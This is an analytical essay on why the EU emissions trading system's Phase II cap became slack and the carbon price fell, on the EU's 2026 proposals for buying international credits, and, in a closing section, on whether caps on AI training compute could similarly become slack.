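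It is harder to say how much renewable energy contributed to the surplus. The European Commission points out that it had allowed for renewables policy when it prepared the 2020 package, so the policy itself should not have made the cap easier to meet. Hermann and Matthes tested this by comparing the growth in renewable electricity that the Commission had assumed in 2008 with the growth in the plans that governments submitted later. To convert electricity into avoided emissions, they assumed that solar power replaces gas, that hydropower and biomass replace coal, and that wind replaces coal and gas in a ratio of three to one.

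The new plans would avoid only about 40 million tonnes more in 2020 than the Commission had assumed. Slower growth had a much larger effect, as Hermann and Matthes expected the EU's GDP in 2020 to be 14–17% lower than the 2008 analysis had assumed. Together, the two changes lowered their forecast of 2020 emissions by about 425 million tonnes.

This is good evidence that renewables policy was a minor cause of the surplus expected in 2020. It is weaker evidence about Phase II, because governments drew up the Phase II caps before the 2008 package existed. The comparison also covers only differences between plans, so it cannot show how much renewable energy those caps had allowed for.

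The calculation also leaves out how governments would have acted without credits. Some might have insisted on higher caps to protect their industries, in which case extra allowances would have replaced some of the missing credits.

A full answer would need a model that simulates Phase II four times, with and without the recession and, in each case, with and without credits. In each simulation, plants would choose how much to cut emissions, how many credits to buy and how many allowances to keep for Phase III, and those choices would determine the carbon price. The model would need realistic assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, the supply of credits and the limits on their use, and what companies expected after 2012. It would also need an estimate of renewable growth without the recession, since the crisis may have changed how fast companies built wind and solar farms.

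*The drivers of emission reductions* (2024), a working paper from Norway's central bank, describes modelling supply and demand separately as the standard approach to explaining lower emissions in the EU ETS. De Perthuis and Trotignon used a model of the whole market, ZEPHYR-Flex, but their purpose was to compare proposals for reform. Running such a model on the four versions of Phase II would show how far price responses and banking change each cause's share of the surplus. It would still need a baseline for an economy without the recession, and the estimates differ most on that baseline.

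## Did the surplus cause the fall in the carbon price?

The price of an allowance fell from almost €30 in mid-2008 to less than €5 in mid-2013. The surplus grew from nothing to more than 1.7 billion allowances over the same five years, but the timing of the two changes did not match. More than half of the price fall, measured in euros, came before there was much of a surplus. The price then held steady for about two years while the surplus kept growing.

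### The price from 2008 to 2013

| | Allowance price | Surplus at the end of the year (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Almost €30 in mid-year, then falling | −24 |
| 2009 | About €10 in early spring, then near €15 | 220 |
| 2010 | Near €15 | 505 |
| 2011 | Near €15 until the summer, then below €10 | 955 |
| 2012 | Below €10 | 1,742 |
| 2013 | Below €5 by mid-year | Over 2,100 |

By April 2009 the price had dropped by around two-thirds, according to Petroleum Economist's *Emissions-trading in the spotlight as the price of carbon sinks* (2009). Yet plants had been slightly short of allowances in 2008. Companies selling allowances to raise cash probably caused some of the drop. Quemin and Trotignon (2019), in *Emissions trading with rolling horizons*, note that the temptation to do this is strongest in a downturn. Such sales would also explain why the price soon recovered to about €15.

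The carbon price began its second fall in mid-2011. The European Commission observed that this fall coincided with faster growth of the surplus, and had no doubt that the 2009 recession had also had a major impact on prices. The second fall was smaller in euros than the lasting fall of 2008–2009 (€10 against €15), but larger in percentage terms.

### Why a spare allowance is worth anything

In Phase I, the trial period before 2008, companies could not carry allowances forward. Once traders understood there were too many, the price fell to zero. Phase II allowances did not expire, so their price depended on what companies expected to pay for allowances years later.

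Suppose that without a cap, plants would emit 100 tonnes in each of two years, and the government issues 100 allowances for the first year and 80 for the second. In each year, the first tonne of cuts costs €1, the second €2, and so on. The plants are 20 allowances short over the two years, and the cheapest solution is to cut ten tonnes in each. In a recession, they would emit only 90 tonnes in the first year, even without a cap.

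| | Normal economy, banking | Recession, banking | Recession, no banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in year 1 | €10 | €5 | €0 |
| Price in year 2 | €10 | €5 | €20 |
| Allowances carried into year 2 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

In the recession, the government issues more allowances in the first year than plants could use, but with banking the price is still €5, because each spare allowance lets a plant avoid a €5 cut in the second year. Plants also carry ten allowances forward in the normal economy, so a surplus does not by itself mean that the cap has failed. Trotignon (2019), in *Intertemporal Emissions Trading and Market Design*, made this point about the EU ETS and argued that the low price came from expectations rather than the accumulated allowances.

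Companies also want a return on the money they tie up in allowances. If they expect a price of €40 in 2020 and want 3% a year, an allowance is worth €32 to them in 2012. If they want 7%, it is worth €23. If the market price were lower, companies could profit by buying allowances and holding them, and their purchases would push the price up. As long as companies are banking freely, the expected price should therefore rise each year at the rate of return they require. This is the Hotelling rule, which the economist Harold Hotelling derived in 1931 for resources such as oil.

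The rule leads to a simple formula for today's price, *p*. Say that companies require a return *r* and plan from this year (year 0) to year *h*. The cost of the last tonne cut rises by *c* euros for each extra million tonnes of cuts in a year. Over the whole planning period, companies expect to be short of *A* million allowances, after using the ones they have banked. In year *t* the price is *p*(1 + *r*)^*t*, so plants cut *p*(1 + *r*)^*t* ÷ *c* million tonnes. These cuts have to add up to *A*, which gives:

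**p = c × A ÷ [1 + (1 + r) + (1 + r)² + … + (1 + r)^h]**

An extra million banked allowances lowers *A* by one million, and so does a forecast that plants will emit a million tonnes less at some point before year *h*. The price reaches zero only when *A* does. (The formula ignores limits on borrowing from later years.)

Quemin and Trotignon estimated *c* at about €0.057, with a return of 3% and a horizon of 13 years. The sum in brackets is then 17.1, so a surplus of 1,742 million allowances lowers the price by only about €6.

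The recession also lowered expected emissions after 2012. Morris found that forecast emissions for the years to 2020 had dropped by 3.5 billion tonnes, which would lower the price by about €12. Hermann and Matthes lowered their forecast for 2020 by 425 million tonnes. If companies expected the same reduction in all 14 years, the price would fall by about €20. Both figures partly overlap with the €6, so they can't be added to it.

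These numbers are rough and somewhat circular, because Quemin and Trotignon chose *c* to fit actual prices. An independent estimate of *c* that they cite, €0.043, gives €9 and €15 instead. Lower expected emissions could therefore explain between a third and four-fifths of the €25 fall. The surplus already in companies' accounts explains much less.

Later prices also suggest that expectations matter more than the size of the surplus. *How does the EU ETS reform impact allowance prices?* (Bocklet and Hintermayer, 2020) points out that the price rose from €5 to over €24 between 2017 and 2019, while the surplus stayed at around 1,650 million allowances. In 2018, however, the EU had adopted a reform that reduced the supply companies could expect.

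### Why most price changes went unexplained

Koch, Fuss and colleagues (2014) made the best-known attempt to test the causes statistically, in *Causes of the EU ETS price drop*. They ran a regression on monthly data from January 2008 to October 2013 to see how far changes in the allowance price followed changes in economic activity, fuel prices, renewable electricity and the supply of international credits.

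Koch and colleagues found that only economic activity and the growth of wind and solar power had a robust effect on the carbon price. All the variables combined explained about 10% of the variation in price changes. Economic conditions reportedly accounted for some 40% of that explained variation and wind and solar for 23%, or about 4% and 2% of the total variation. Credits had a tiny effect. The researchers concluded that their findings do not support the common view that falling demand was the main cause of the low price.

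The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release about the study, "Carbon price drop: recession innocent" (2014), went further than the study by attributing at most 10% of the price decline to the recession and renewables. This does not follow from the regression, which measures how well the variables track monthly price changes rather than how much of the total fall they caused.

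Suppose a weak economy lowered the price by €0.40 every month for 60 months, while random trading moved it up or down by €2 a month and cancelled out in the end. The price would fall by €24, all of it because of the economy. But a regression on monthly changes would explain none of the variation, because the steady €0.40 fall would end up in the constant term. The method can detect sudden shocks but is bad at detecting a slow build-up like that of the surplus.

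The relationship between the carbon price and its causes may also have changed during Phase II. A review by Hintermann, Peterson and Rickels, *Price and market behavior in phase II of the EU ETS*, found broad agreement that fuel prices and other factors affecting the need for emissions cuts drive the allowance price. It also found that this relationship was not robust, most likely because the cheapest way of cutting emissions changes with economic conditions. If so, a single regression covering both the boom of early 2008 and the stagnation of 2012 would fit neither period very well.

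The result for credits is the least informative. Koch and colleagues reportedly used the number of CERs issued as a stand-in for those surrendered, and left out ERUs, the main type used for 2012. A more basic problem is that governments had set the limits on credits years in advance. If traders expected plants to use nearly all of their entitlements, that expectation had already lowered the price in 2008, and traders had no reason to react when another batch of credits arrived.

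### Doubts about the future of the market

Adding policy announcements to the regression reportedly raised the share of variation in price changes that it explained from about 10% to 44%. This is decent evidence that politics moved the price, but the 44% may overstate the effect. If an announcement has its own variable that applies to a single month, the regression will fit that month's price change perfectly, whatever caused it.

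Koch thought it likely that investors doubted whether the EU would carry out its long-term climate targets. In a 2014 survey cited by Quemin and Trotignon, 30% of market participants thought the EU ETS would no longer exist after 2020. Such doubts could lower the price years earlier. Suppose a trader expected an allowance to be worth €40 in 2020 if the market survived and nothing otherwise. With a 30% chance of abolition, the expected value would be €28, and at a 3% annual return the trader would pay €22 in 2012, compared with €32 if the market were certain to survive.

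But the survey came after the price had collapsed, and a price below €5 was itself a reason to doubt that the market would last. *Reforming the European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a thesis by Grosjean, one of Koch's co-authors, provides better evidence on timing. It includes an event study of the political process of adjusting the cap, which measures how prices reacted around particular dates. Grosjean found that the slow process exposed a lack of agreement about what the EU ETS was for, and that this contributed to the price decline.

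This can't explain the first fall and only partly explains the second. The price was below €10 by the end of 2011, almost a year before the Commission formally proposed to postpone some auctions.

The surplus also made the price much more sensitive to doubts about policy, so the two causes are less separate than they appear in this debate. If companies had needed every allowance before 2020, they would have cared little whether the market existed in 2021. But once they expected some two billion spare allowances in 2020, the value of an extra allowance depended on rules that nobody had written yet. Many of the political arguments that moved the price were also about whether to remove the surplus.

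### How far ahead companies look

The textbook Hotelling rule assumes that companies plan until the end of the market, many decades away. Quemin and Trotignon replaced this with a rolling horizon. In their model, companies forecast emissions and supply for a fixed number of years, work out the cheapest plan, and carry out only its first year. The next year they update their forecasts and plan again.

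They compared two versions of the model with actual data for 2008–2017:

| | Unlimited horizon | Rolling horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Years that companies look ahead | No limit | 13 |
| Return required | 7% | 3% |
| Typical error in banked allowances | 53 million | 65 million |
| Typical error in the yearly price | €4.00 | €2.10 |

Both versions reproduce the number of banked allowances about equally well, but the rolling-horizon version fits the price about twice as well. It also matches the direction and size of yearly price changes more closely. The horizon changes little with the assumed return, from 12 years at 1% to 16 years at 6%.

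Quemin and Trotignon prefer 3% because it matches the gap between the prices of allowances for delivery now and in later years. But a bank can buy an allowance today and at the same time sell it for delivery next year, which locks in a profit with no price risk, so the gap reflects the return holders want on a nearly riskless investment. A company that simply keeps its spare allowances is exposed to price changes and will probably want a higher return. The better price fit is a stronger argument for 3%, although it rests on only ten yearly prices.

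Bocklet and Hintermayer modelled the market from 2013 and found that the price would have fallen to zero if companies had planned only a very short time ahead, because they already held enough allowances for that period. The actual price never reached zero, so companies as a whole must have looked further ahead.

With a ten-year horizon, Bocklet and Hintermayer's model came close to the actual price of about €5 in 2013. But it predicted that companies would hold only 900 million allowances in 2018, about half the true number. Bocklet and Hintermayer added hedging to the model to explain why companies held so many.

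### Allowances held as a hedge

Power companies hold a certain number of allowances to hedge their advance sales of electricity, whatever they expect the carbon price to do. Once they have enough, other investors have to hold the rest. Quemin and Trotignon cite research suggesting that these investors require much higher returns. If they want 15% a year, for instance, an allowance that will be worth €40 in 2020 is worth only €13 to them in 2012. A growing surplus could therefore lower the price even if nobody changed their forecast of the 2020 price.

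This can explain the second fall only if the surplus outgrew hedging needs in 2011. A 2009 study by Eurelectric, the power industry's association, can be used for a rough check. Quemin and Trotignon cite it as showing that companies hedge 80% of their emissions one year ahead, 40% two years ahead and 20% three years ahead. Bocklet and Hintermayer cite the same study for shares of at least 60%, 30% and 10%.

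The table applies both schedules to the power sector's 2011 emissions of 1,068 million tonnes. It counts hedging only for emissions from 2013 on, because power companies received most of their earlier allowances for free. Figures are in millions of allowances.

| End of year | Hedging needs | Surplus | Surplus beyond hedging needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 110–210 | 505 | 290–400 |
| 2011 | 430–640 | 955 | 310–530 |
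| 2012 | 1,070–1,500 | 1,742 | 250–670 |

Hedging needs grew almost as fast as the surplus because 2013 was getting closer. The part of the surplus that investors had to hold rose by at most 130 million allowances in 2011, which seems too little to explain why the price fell by a third or more that year. It may have mattered more in 2012, when the EU was also selling Phase III allowances early.

In the model by Bocklet and Hintermayer, hedging alone hardly affects the price before the later reforms, because companies have more than enough allowances for it. However, it explains why companies held so many allowances after the reforms. The model fits the market best with a ten-year horizon and hedging of 50%, 25% and 8% of emissions over the next three years. It then gives prices of €4 in 2013 and €26 in 2019, and 1,630 million banked allowances in 2018, all close to the actual figures.

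The model's fit is impressive, but its horizon and hedging schedule were chosen to achieve it. The model also assumes that plants would emit 2,130 million tonnes a year without a carbon price, although actual emissions were 1,867 million in 2012. This makes allowances look scarcer than companies had reason to expect, so the model may produce a low price only if the horizon is short. Because it starts in 2013, it can test an explanation of the low price at the end of the fall, but not of the fall itself.

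### Which explanation fits best

The explanations predict different price paths:

| Explanation | Mid-2008 to early 2009 | 2009 to mid-2011 | Mid-2011 to mid-2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price follows the size of the surplus | Little change | Steady fall | Steep fall |
| Companies look only a few years ahead | Fall | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Companies look 10 to 15 years ahead | Steep fall on news of the recession | Stable while forecasts are stable | Fall as forecasts worsen again |
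| The surplus exceeds hedging needs | Little change | Little change | Fall, mostly in 2012 |
| Investors doubt the policy | Little change | Little change | Fall as reform stalls |
| **What happened** | **Steep fall, then partial recovery** | **Stable near €15** | **Fall to under €5** |

The best explanation is that traders were looking 10 to 15 years ahead, because only this accounts for both price falls and the stable years between them. In mid-2011 the outlook was still good enough for the EU to fear a shortage. Over the following year, the euro area's debt crisis made a recovery much less likely. Doubts about policy probably deepened the second fall, and hedging may have slowed it until the end of 2012.

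Bjørnland, Cross and Kapfhammer (2024), in *The Drivers of Emission Reductions in the European Carbon Market*, provide some independent support. They used a statistical model that separates changes in allowance supply from changes in demand, and estimated that when an industrial slump cuts emissions by 1%, the price falls by €1.21. Emissions in the EU ETS fell by about 11% in 2009, mostly because of lower output, which would imply a price fall of about €13. This is close to the lasting fall of about €15, but scaling up a small effect is risky, especially since their data run to 2021 and include much higher prices.

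The same estimate can't explain the second fall, because emissions in 2012 were almost the same as in 2009. But the outlook had changed. In 2009 companies could treat low emissions as temporary and keep their spare allowances for a recovery, which they had much less reason to expect by 2012.

The surplus and the low price were therefore largely two results of the same fall in demand. The allowances that had piled up by the end of 2012 did lower the price, but probably by much less than the full €25. Credits also lowered it. Applying the formula and the estimates by Quemin and Trotignon to the 1,650 million credits that the EU allowed up to 2020 gives a reduction of about €5.50. But most of that reduction should have been in the price since 2008, when plants were already entitled to use 1,400 million of those credits, so credits better explain why the price was low than why it fell.

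## Could credits be let in again without creating another surplus?

The Phase II rules gave plants a fixed right to use credits, granted years in advance, and plants kept it when demand for allowances collapsed. In its November 2012 market report, the European Commission suggested that after 2020 the EU could instead admit credits only after strong and sustained rises in the allowance price. Under such a rule, plants would probably have used no credits for 2009 to 2012, because the price never returned to its 2008 peak.

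With a price trigger, there may be hardly any good credits to buy when the price rises, because projects take years to deliver credits and few developers will start one for a market that may never open. A public agency could prevent this by buying credits early and holding them until allowances are scarce.

The EU removed the old surplus by postponing auctions of 900 million allowances from 2014–2016 and, in 2019, starting the Market Stability Reserve, which cuts auctions when too many allowances are in circulation and adds to them when there are too few. The postponed allowances went into the reserve, and the EU has removed over 3 billion allowances since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026).

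### What the 2026 climate law allows

In March 2026 the EU amended its Climate Law to require net emissions in 2040 to be 90% below their 1990 level. From 2036, international credits may count towards this target, up to 5% of 1990 net emissions, so the EU would still have to cut its own net emissions by at least 85%. The credits must come under Article 6 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets countries trade emission cuts through bilateral deals or a UN mechanism.

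The law does not explain how the 5% adds up over several years. *Article 6 credits in the EU ETS 1* (Montrone, Leukers and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the German Environment Agency, works through three readings. Net emissions in 1990 were 4,726 million tonnes, so 5% is 236 million tonnes. The table gives the maximum number of credits under each reading, in millions.

| Reading | 2036 | 2037 | 2038 | 2039 | 2040 | Total |
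|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in total, spread over five years | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 236 |
| 1% in 2036, rising to 5% in 2040 | 47 | 95 | 142 | 189 | 236 | 709 |
| 5% in every year | 236 | 236 | 236 | 236 | 236 | 1,182 |

The largest total is five times the smallest (236 million credits) and exceeds the 1,059 million credits that plants and airlines used in Phase II, but it covers the whole economy, not just the EU ETS. The Commission evidently does not use the smallest total, since its July 2026 proposal provides for 260 million credits for the EU ETS alone.

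The actual limit also depends on details the law leaves open. If the EU lets users carry unused amounts into later years, as it did with Phase II entitlements, credit use could exceed 5% in a single year. Under the law, governments may also be allowed to meet up to 5% of their own post-2030 targets with credits, but Montrone and colleagues find it unclear whether those credits would count towards the same ceiling.

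### Four ways to use a central buyer

Montrone and colleagues argue that a central public buyer would do better than the thousands of companies that bought credits in Phase II. Such a buyer could insist on quality, sign long contracts with project developers, control how many units reach the market, and keep any profit for public use. They compare four ways of turning the buyer's purchases into allowances.

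The agency could put one new allowance into the Market Stability Reserve for each credit it buys. The reserve releases allowances only when fewer than 400 million are in circulation, and then at most 100 million a year. In a slump like the one in 2009, the new allowances would stay in the reserve. The agency would have to pay for the credits long before it earned anything from the allowances, and companies would see little relief for years.

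A special sale would offer cheaper allowances to selected plants, such as those with hard-to-avoid emissions. In one design, the minimum price is 70% of the market price, and each plant can buy allowances for up to 5% of its emissions. For every allowance sold, the EU cancels one from the reserve or an upcoming auction, so the total number of allowances does not rise.

Suppose allowances cost €80 and credits €40. A plant that emits a million tonnes could buy 50,000 allowances at €56 in a special sale and save €1.2 million. For each one, governments would make €16 on the credit but give up an €80 auction sale, leaving them €64 worse off. Of that €64, €24 would go to the plant and €40 would pay for an emissions cut abroad. A special sale therefore subsidises the plant and funds extra climate protection, and governments may not want to pay for both.

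The special sale also keeps supply constant only if the cancelled allowance comes from an auction. An allowance in the reserve was not available to anyone, so replacing it with one that a plant can use immediately raises the number in circulation.

The agency could instead add the new allowances to ordinary auctions. This would lower the price for every company, in proportion to the number of credits bought. Alternatively, the EU could raise the cap in advance and buy the credits afterwards. If the agency then found too few good credits, plants would still have the extra allowances, and emissions would rise without a matching cut elsewhere.

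| Method | Total supply of allowances | If demand collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Through the reserve | Rises with each credit | New allowances stay in the reserve |
| Special sale | Unchanged | No increase in the total |
| Ordinary auctions | Rises with each credit | New allowances keep coming unless the agency stops buying |
| Higher cap in advance | Rises even if the agency buys no credits | The higher cap remains |

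Montrone and colleagues favour further work on the special sale and consider a higher cap the least suitable method. The reserve is at least as good as the special sale at avoiding a surplus, because it releases allowances only when the market is short.

They also suggest that the agency stop buying when good credits cost more than a set share of the allowance price, such as 70%. Phase II prices show why this test is weak. In 2011 CERs cost €11.20 on average, or 77% of the allowance price, so the agency would have stopped buying. In 2012 the glut had pushed credits down to about half the allowance price or less, so the agency could have bought as many as its budget allowed in the year when the surplus grew fastest. A trigger based on the allowance price alone, as the Commission suggested in 2012, would have kept credits out in both years.

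Another of their safeguards would let the agency cancel allowances backed by credits if the market turned out to be oversupplied. Taxpayers would then lose the expected auction revenue, but the cuts abroad would be a net gain for the climate if they were real.

### The Commission's proposal

On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for the EU ETS after 2030. Plants would continue to surrender only allowances. The Commission would set aside up to 260 million allowances from the cap, auction them, and use the proceeds to buy up to 260 million credits between 2036 and 2040. The magazine Renewable Matter points out that a separate law still has to create the facility that would buy the credits.

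The extra room for emissions comes from a slower fall in the cap. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the rate for 2036–2040 allows for the planned purchases. Each year, the cap would fall by 1.7% of a fixed historical amount, compared with 2.7% if the EU made the whole 90% cut at home.

The cap on the slower path is one point higher than on the faster path in 2036, and the gap grows by one point a year to five points in 2040, for a total of 15 points over the five years. If those 15 points equal 260 million allowances, each point equals about 17 million, and the 2040 cap is about 87 million allowances higher on the slower path.

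This also helps explain a figure in the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), which puts the extra room at "up to 2%" without giving a base. Renewable Matter works out that the base must be 1990 net emissions, 2% of which is about 95 million tonnes. The EU ETS would therefore use about two of the five percentage points in the Climate Law, and the proposal does not allocate the other three.

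By 31 January 2033, the Commission would have to report on whether enough good credits are likely to be available at a reasonable cost. If they are not, the cap would fall by 2.7% a year from 2036. The unused allowances would go to a planned Industrial Decarbonisation Bank to help factories cut emissions, according to *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), a summary by the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments with carbon markets.

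Of the four methods, this most resembles raising the cap in advance, with a check before the increase takes effect. The check could stop the EU from loosening the cap for credits that don't exist, but it has only two outcomes. If the Commission expected to find 130 million good credits, it would have to choose between setting too loose a cap and buying none of them. A sliding scale would avoid this. For example, with half the credits, the cap could fall by 2.2% a year.

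A recession could also leave too little money to buy the credits. At €80 each, 260 million allowances would raise €20.8 billion, enough to buy 260 million credits at up to €80 each. Suppose credits cost €60 and a slump halves the allowance price to €40 before the Commission has sold any allowances. The sales would then raise €10.4 billion, enough for only 173 million credits. The cap would still be 260 million looser, and credits would not offset the other 87 million tonnes unless the EU found more money.

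The proposal's credit purchases end in 2040, but unless a later law steepens the decline, the cap would also stay about 87 million allowances a year higher after that date than on the faster path. Montrone and colleagues warn that raising the cap in advance may create political pressure to keep relying on credits. A cap that stays higher after the purchases end would add to that pressure.

### Is this safer than Phase II?

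| | Phase II | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of credits | Each company | The Commission |
| Maximum over five years | About 1,400 million | 260 million |
| Yearly average | 280 million | 52 million |
| What plants surrender | Allowances or credits | Allowances only |
| Review before credits affect supply | None | Report by January 2033 |
| Automatic response to a surplus | None | Market Stability Reserve |

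The new limit is less than a fifth of the old one, but the market will also be much smaller. Renewable Matter estimates that 2% of the cap in the late 2030s will be 5–10 million tonnes, which implies a cap of 250–500 million allowances a year. An average of 52 million credits a year would be 10–21% of that cap. In Phase II, the limit averaged 13.6% of allocations. The Commission is therefore proposing roughly as much extra supply, relative to the size of the market, as Phase II allowed.

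The controls are clearly better than in Phase II. No company would hold a right to use credits, so companies could not rush to use them before a deadline, as they did for 2012. A single buyer could also refuse poor credits, and around half of those used in Phase II probably did not represent real cuts. But the EU would still decide on the extra supply years ahead. The 2033 report will cover effects on the EU ETS, but the steeper path would return only if there were too few suitable credits, not if there were a recession in 2037.

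In that case the EU would have to rely on the Market Stability Reserve, which the Commission also wants to change. The reserve now takes in up to 24% of the allowances in circulation each year when there are too many. From 2028 the rate would be 12%, and the full rate would apply only when more than 947 million allowances were in circulation, a threshold that would fall by 4% a year from 2029.

The surplus at the end of Phase II was 1,742 million. If nothing else changed, the reserve would bring a surplus of that size below 947 million in three years at a rate of 24%, and in five years at 12%. A surplus that large is unlikely in the smaller market of the late 2030s, but the lower rate would slow the response to any surplus.

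In April 2026 the Commission also proposed to stop cancelling the allowances in the reserve above 400 million. Those allowances could return to the market in later years. The reserve would still protect the price during a slump, but it would postpone the excess supply instead of removing it.

### The arguments over credits

Much of the opposition predates the July proposal. Montrone and colleagues report that Carbon Market Watch called for "an absolute no to offsets", and that the Öko-Institut warned that other planned reforms already risked another lasting oversupply. The Öko-Institut and NewClimate Institute argue that the EU should buy credits only to go beyond a 90% cut. The German Environment Agency also advises against relying on credits to meet the 2040 target.

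The Commission wrote in 2025 that credits "should not play a role for compliance in the EU carbon market". Its proposal follows this only in the narrow sense that plants would not surrender credits. Plants could still emit more because the Commission planned to buy the credits. Öko-Institut's *Out of balance*, a policy brief on the proposal, describes the allowances set aside to pay for credits as additional ones that the cap's slower decline makes available.

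Good credits may also cost more than they seem to. Montrone and colleagues suggest, for example, that the EU give 10% of the credits to a fund for adapting to climate change, cancel another 10% to benefit the climate, and leave 30% of the cuts to the host country. If all three shares come out of the same 100 credits, the EU can count only 50. A cut costing €30 a tonne would then cost €60 for each tonne the EU could count.

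WWF estimated that the proposal would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions, while Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, put the figure at 1.4 billion (Dwyer, *Q&A*, Carbon Brief, 2026). A WWF press release, *Commission proposal for the Emission Trading System incompatible with 2040 climate target* (EUbusiness, 2026), cited a report that found the proposal incompatible with the 90% target. Credits can explain only a small part of either estimate, since 260 million tonnes is 13% of WWF's figure and 19% of Bloss's. Most of the extra emissions must come from other parts of the reform, such as the slower fall in the cap from 2031 to 2035.

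The case for credits is that the last emissions cuts within Europe will be the hardest, especially in industries such as cement and steel. Paying for cheaper cuts abroad would give factories more time to change their equipment. A system that companies can afford may also be more likely to survive politically. In March 2026, ten countries including Italy, Hungary and Poland called the EU ETS an "existential risk" to key industries.

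Business groups want more certainty about credits. Dwyer quotes the head of BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, who is worried about the credits' "uncertain role". Aurora D'Aprile of IETA called for early preparation and more certainty about a pilot phase from 2031, which the Climate Law permits but does not require. Renewable Matter also argues for settling the pilot now, because host countries need approval procedures and monitoring systems years before the first purchases in 2036.

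Their point about lead times is sound, and ignoring it could leave the Commission with few good credits to buy. But the EU can give project developers certainty without promising plants a looser cap. The agency could sign contracts early, keep the credits it receives, and create allowances only when the market is short. The public would then pay for any credits that turned out to be unnecessary. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, similarly wants credits in a "strategic last resort reserve".

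### Where the negotiations stand

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve the proposal. EU leaders aim for a deal by the end of March 2027. Ireland wanted one by the end of 2026, when its Council presidency ends. In September, the member states agreed their position on changes to the Market Stability Reserve, and they must now negotiate those changes with Parliament.

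A compromise text on the wider reform leaked in November. Euronews' *EU's 2040 climate target at risk as bloc waters down carbon market* (2026) reported that the text was meant to protect industry from rising carbon costs, and that environmental groups objected to its concessions on free allowances and international credits.

The Commission had planned to present a separate law on credits in late 2026. In November, the Clean Air Task Force still described the law as upcoming in *International Credits and Post-2030 National Climate Targets*, its announcement of a webinar on the 24th. The Öko-Institut, in a notice of the same title for the same event, expected it "by early next year".

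That law must specify which credits qualify, how the purchasing facility works and whether there will be a pilot phase. It may also specify who can use the remaining three percentage points. Sweden already buys credits under agreements with countries such as Ghana and Nepal, and Germany is setting up its own purchasing facility. According to Renewable Matter, nobody has yet decided whether such national purchases count towards the EU's 5%.

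## What could make a cap on AI computing power slack?

The EU fixed its Phase II emissions cap years in advance, and a recession and a billion international offset credits then left it too loose. Some researchers now propose capping the computation that developers use to train AI models, which is also hard to forecast. Such a cap would stop constraining developers if their demand fell below it, as demand for emissions allowances did in 2009. It could also become less effective even if developers used all the computation it allowed, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation.

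### What a compute cap would limit

Developers train AI models on specialised chips and measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The largest training runs are approaching 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans until someone knows how to make it safe. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's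 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Other proposals set looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of computation. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The two loosest also limit processing speed, one to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and the other to 10²⁰. At 10²⁰, a developer would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. At 10¹⁹ it would take more than three years, so the speed limit would be the stricter one in practice.

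Supporters of these limits focus on computation because it strongly affects what a model can do and is relatively easy to monitor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", calls training compute a key determinant of a model's capabilities. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few can run it afterwards. A handful of factories make nearly all of these chips. Governments therefore have a much better chance of controlling training than the use of a finished model.

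Most of these proposals limit each training run, whereas the EU ETS limits total emissions. A closer parallel would be a cap on all computation, divided into quotas that states or firms could trade. Bornstein and Bedi propose a market of this kind for the computation that companies use to run their models. They want to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete, so their market is meant to encourage efficiency. But greater efficiency would weaken a cap meant to limit what AI can do, because companies could do more with the same amount of computation.

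### A slump after a boom

Suppose governments agree in 2026 on a total compute cap for the next three years. Developers currently use 100 units a year, and governments expect demand to grow 2.5-fold each year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown at that rate since 2024. To make the cap bind, governments set it at 80% of the forecast. Then investors lose confidence, and demand stops growing after 2027.

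| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Cap | 200 | 500 | 1,250 |
| Actual demand | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Unused quota | 0 | 250 | 1,000 |

By 2029 developers would use only a fifth of the quota, although demand never fell. If demand kept growing by 25% a year after 2027, they would still use less than a third. The recession left EU emissions only modestly below the forecast, but a cap that follows a forecast of 2.5-fold growth can end up several times too high within two years.

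Demand today shows no sign of such a slump. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings from the AI research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

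That makes a slack cap very unlikely now, but it is weak evidence about 2029. The EU ETS was also tight in 2008, a year before its surplus appeared. Growth in AI chip sales has slowed since a surge in 2023, so quotas extrapolated from that surge would have been too high.

Spending on computation is also an imperfect measure of its use. In a slump, companies would buy fewer chips, but the ones they already owned would still work. Owners could rent them out cheaply as long as the rent covered electricity and other running costs. Use would probably fall much less than investment.

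A recession is less likely to make a strict cap slack than a loose one. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a thousandth of the computing used in the largest training runs, so almost no recession could make it slack. By Grubb's estimate, the Phase II cap was only about 9% below business-as-usual emissions. Falling demand is mainly a problem for caps close to what developers would do anyway, which are also the caps that companies would resist least.

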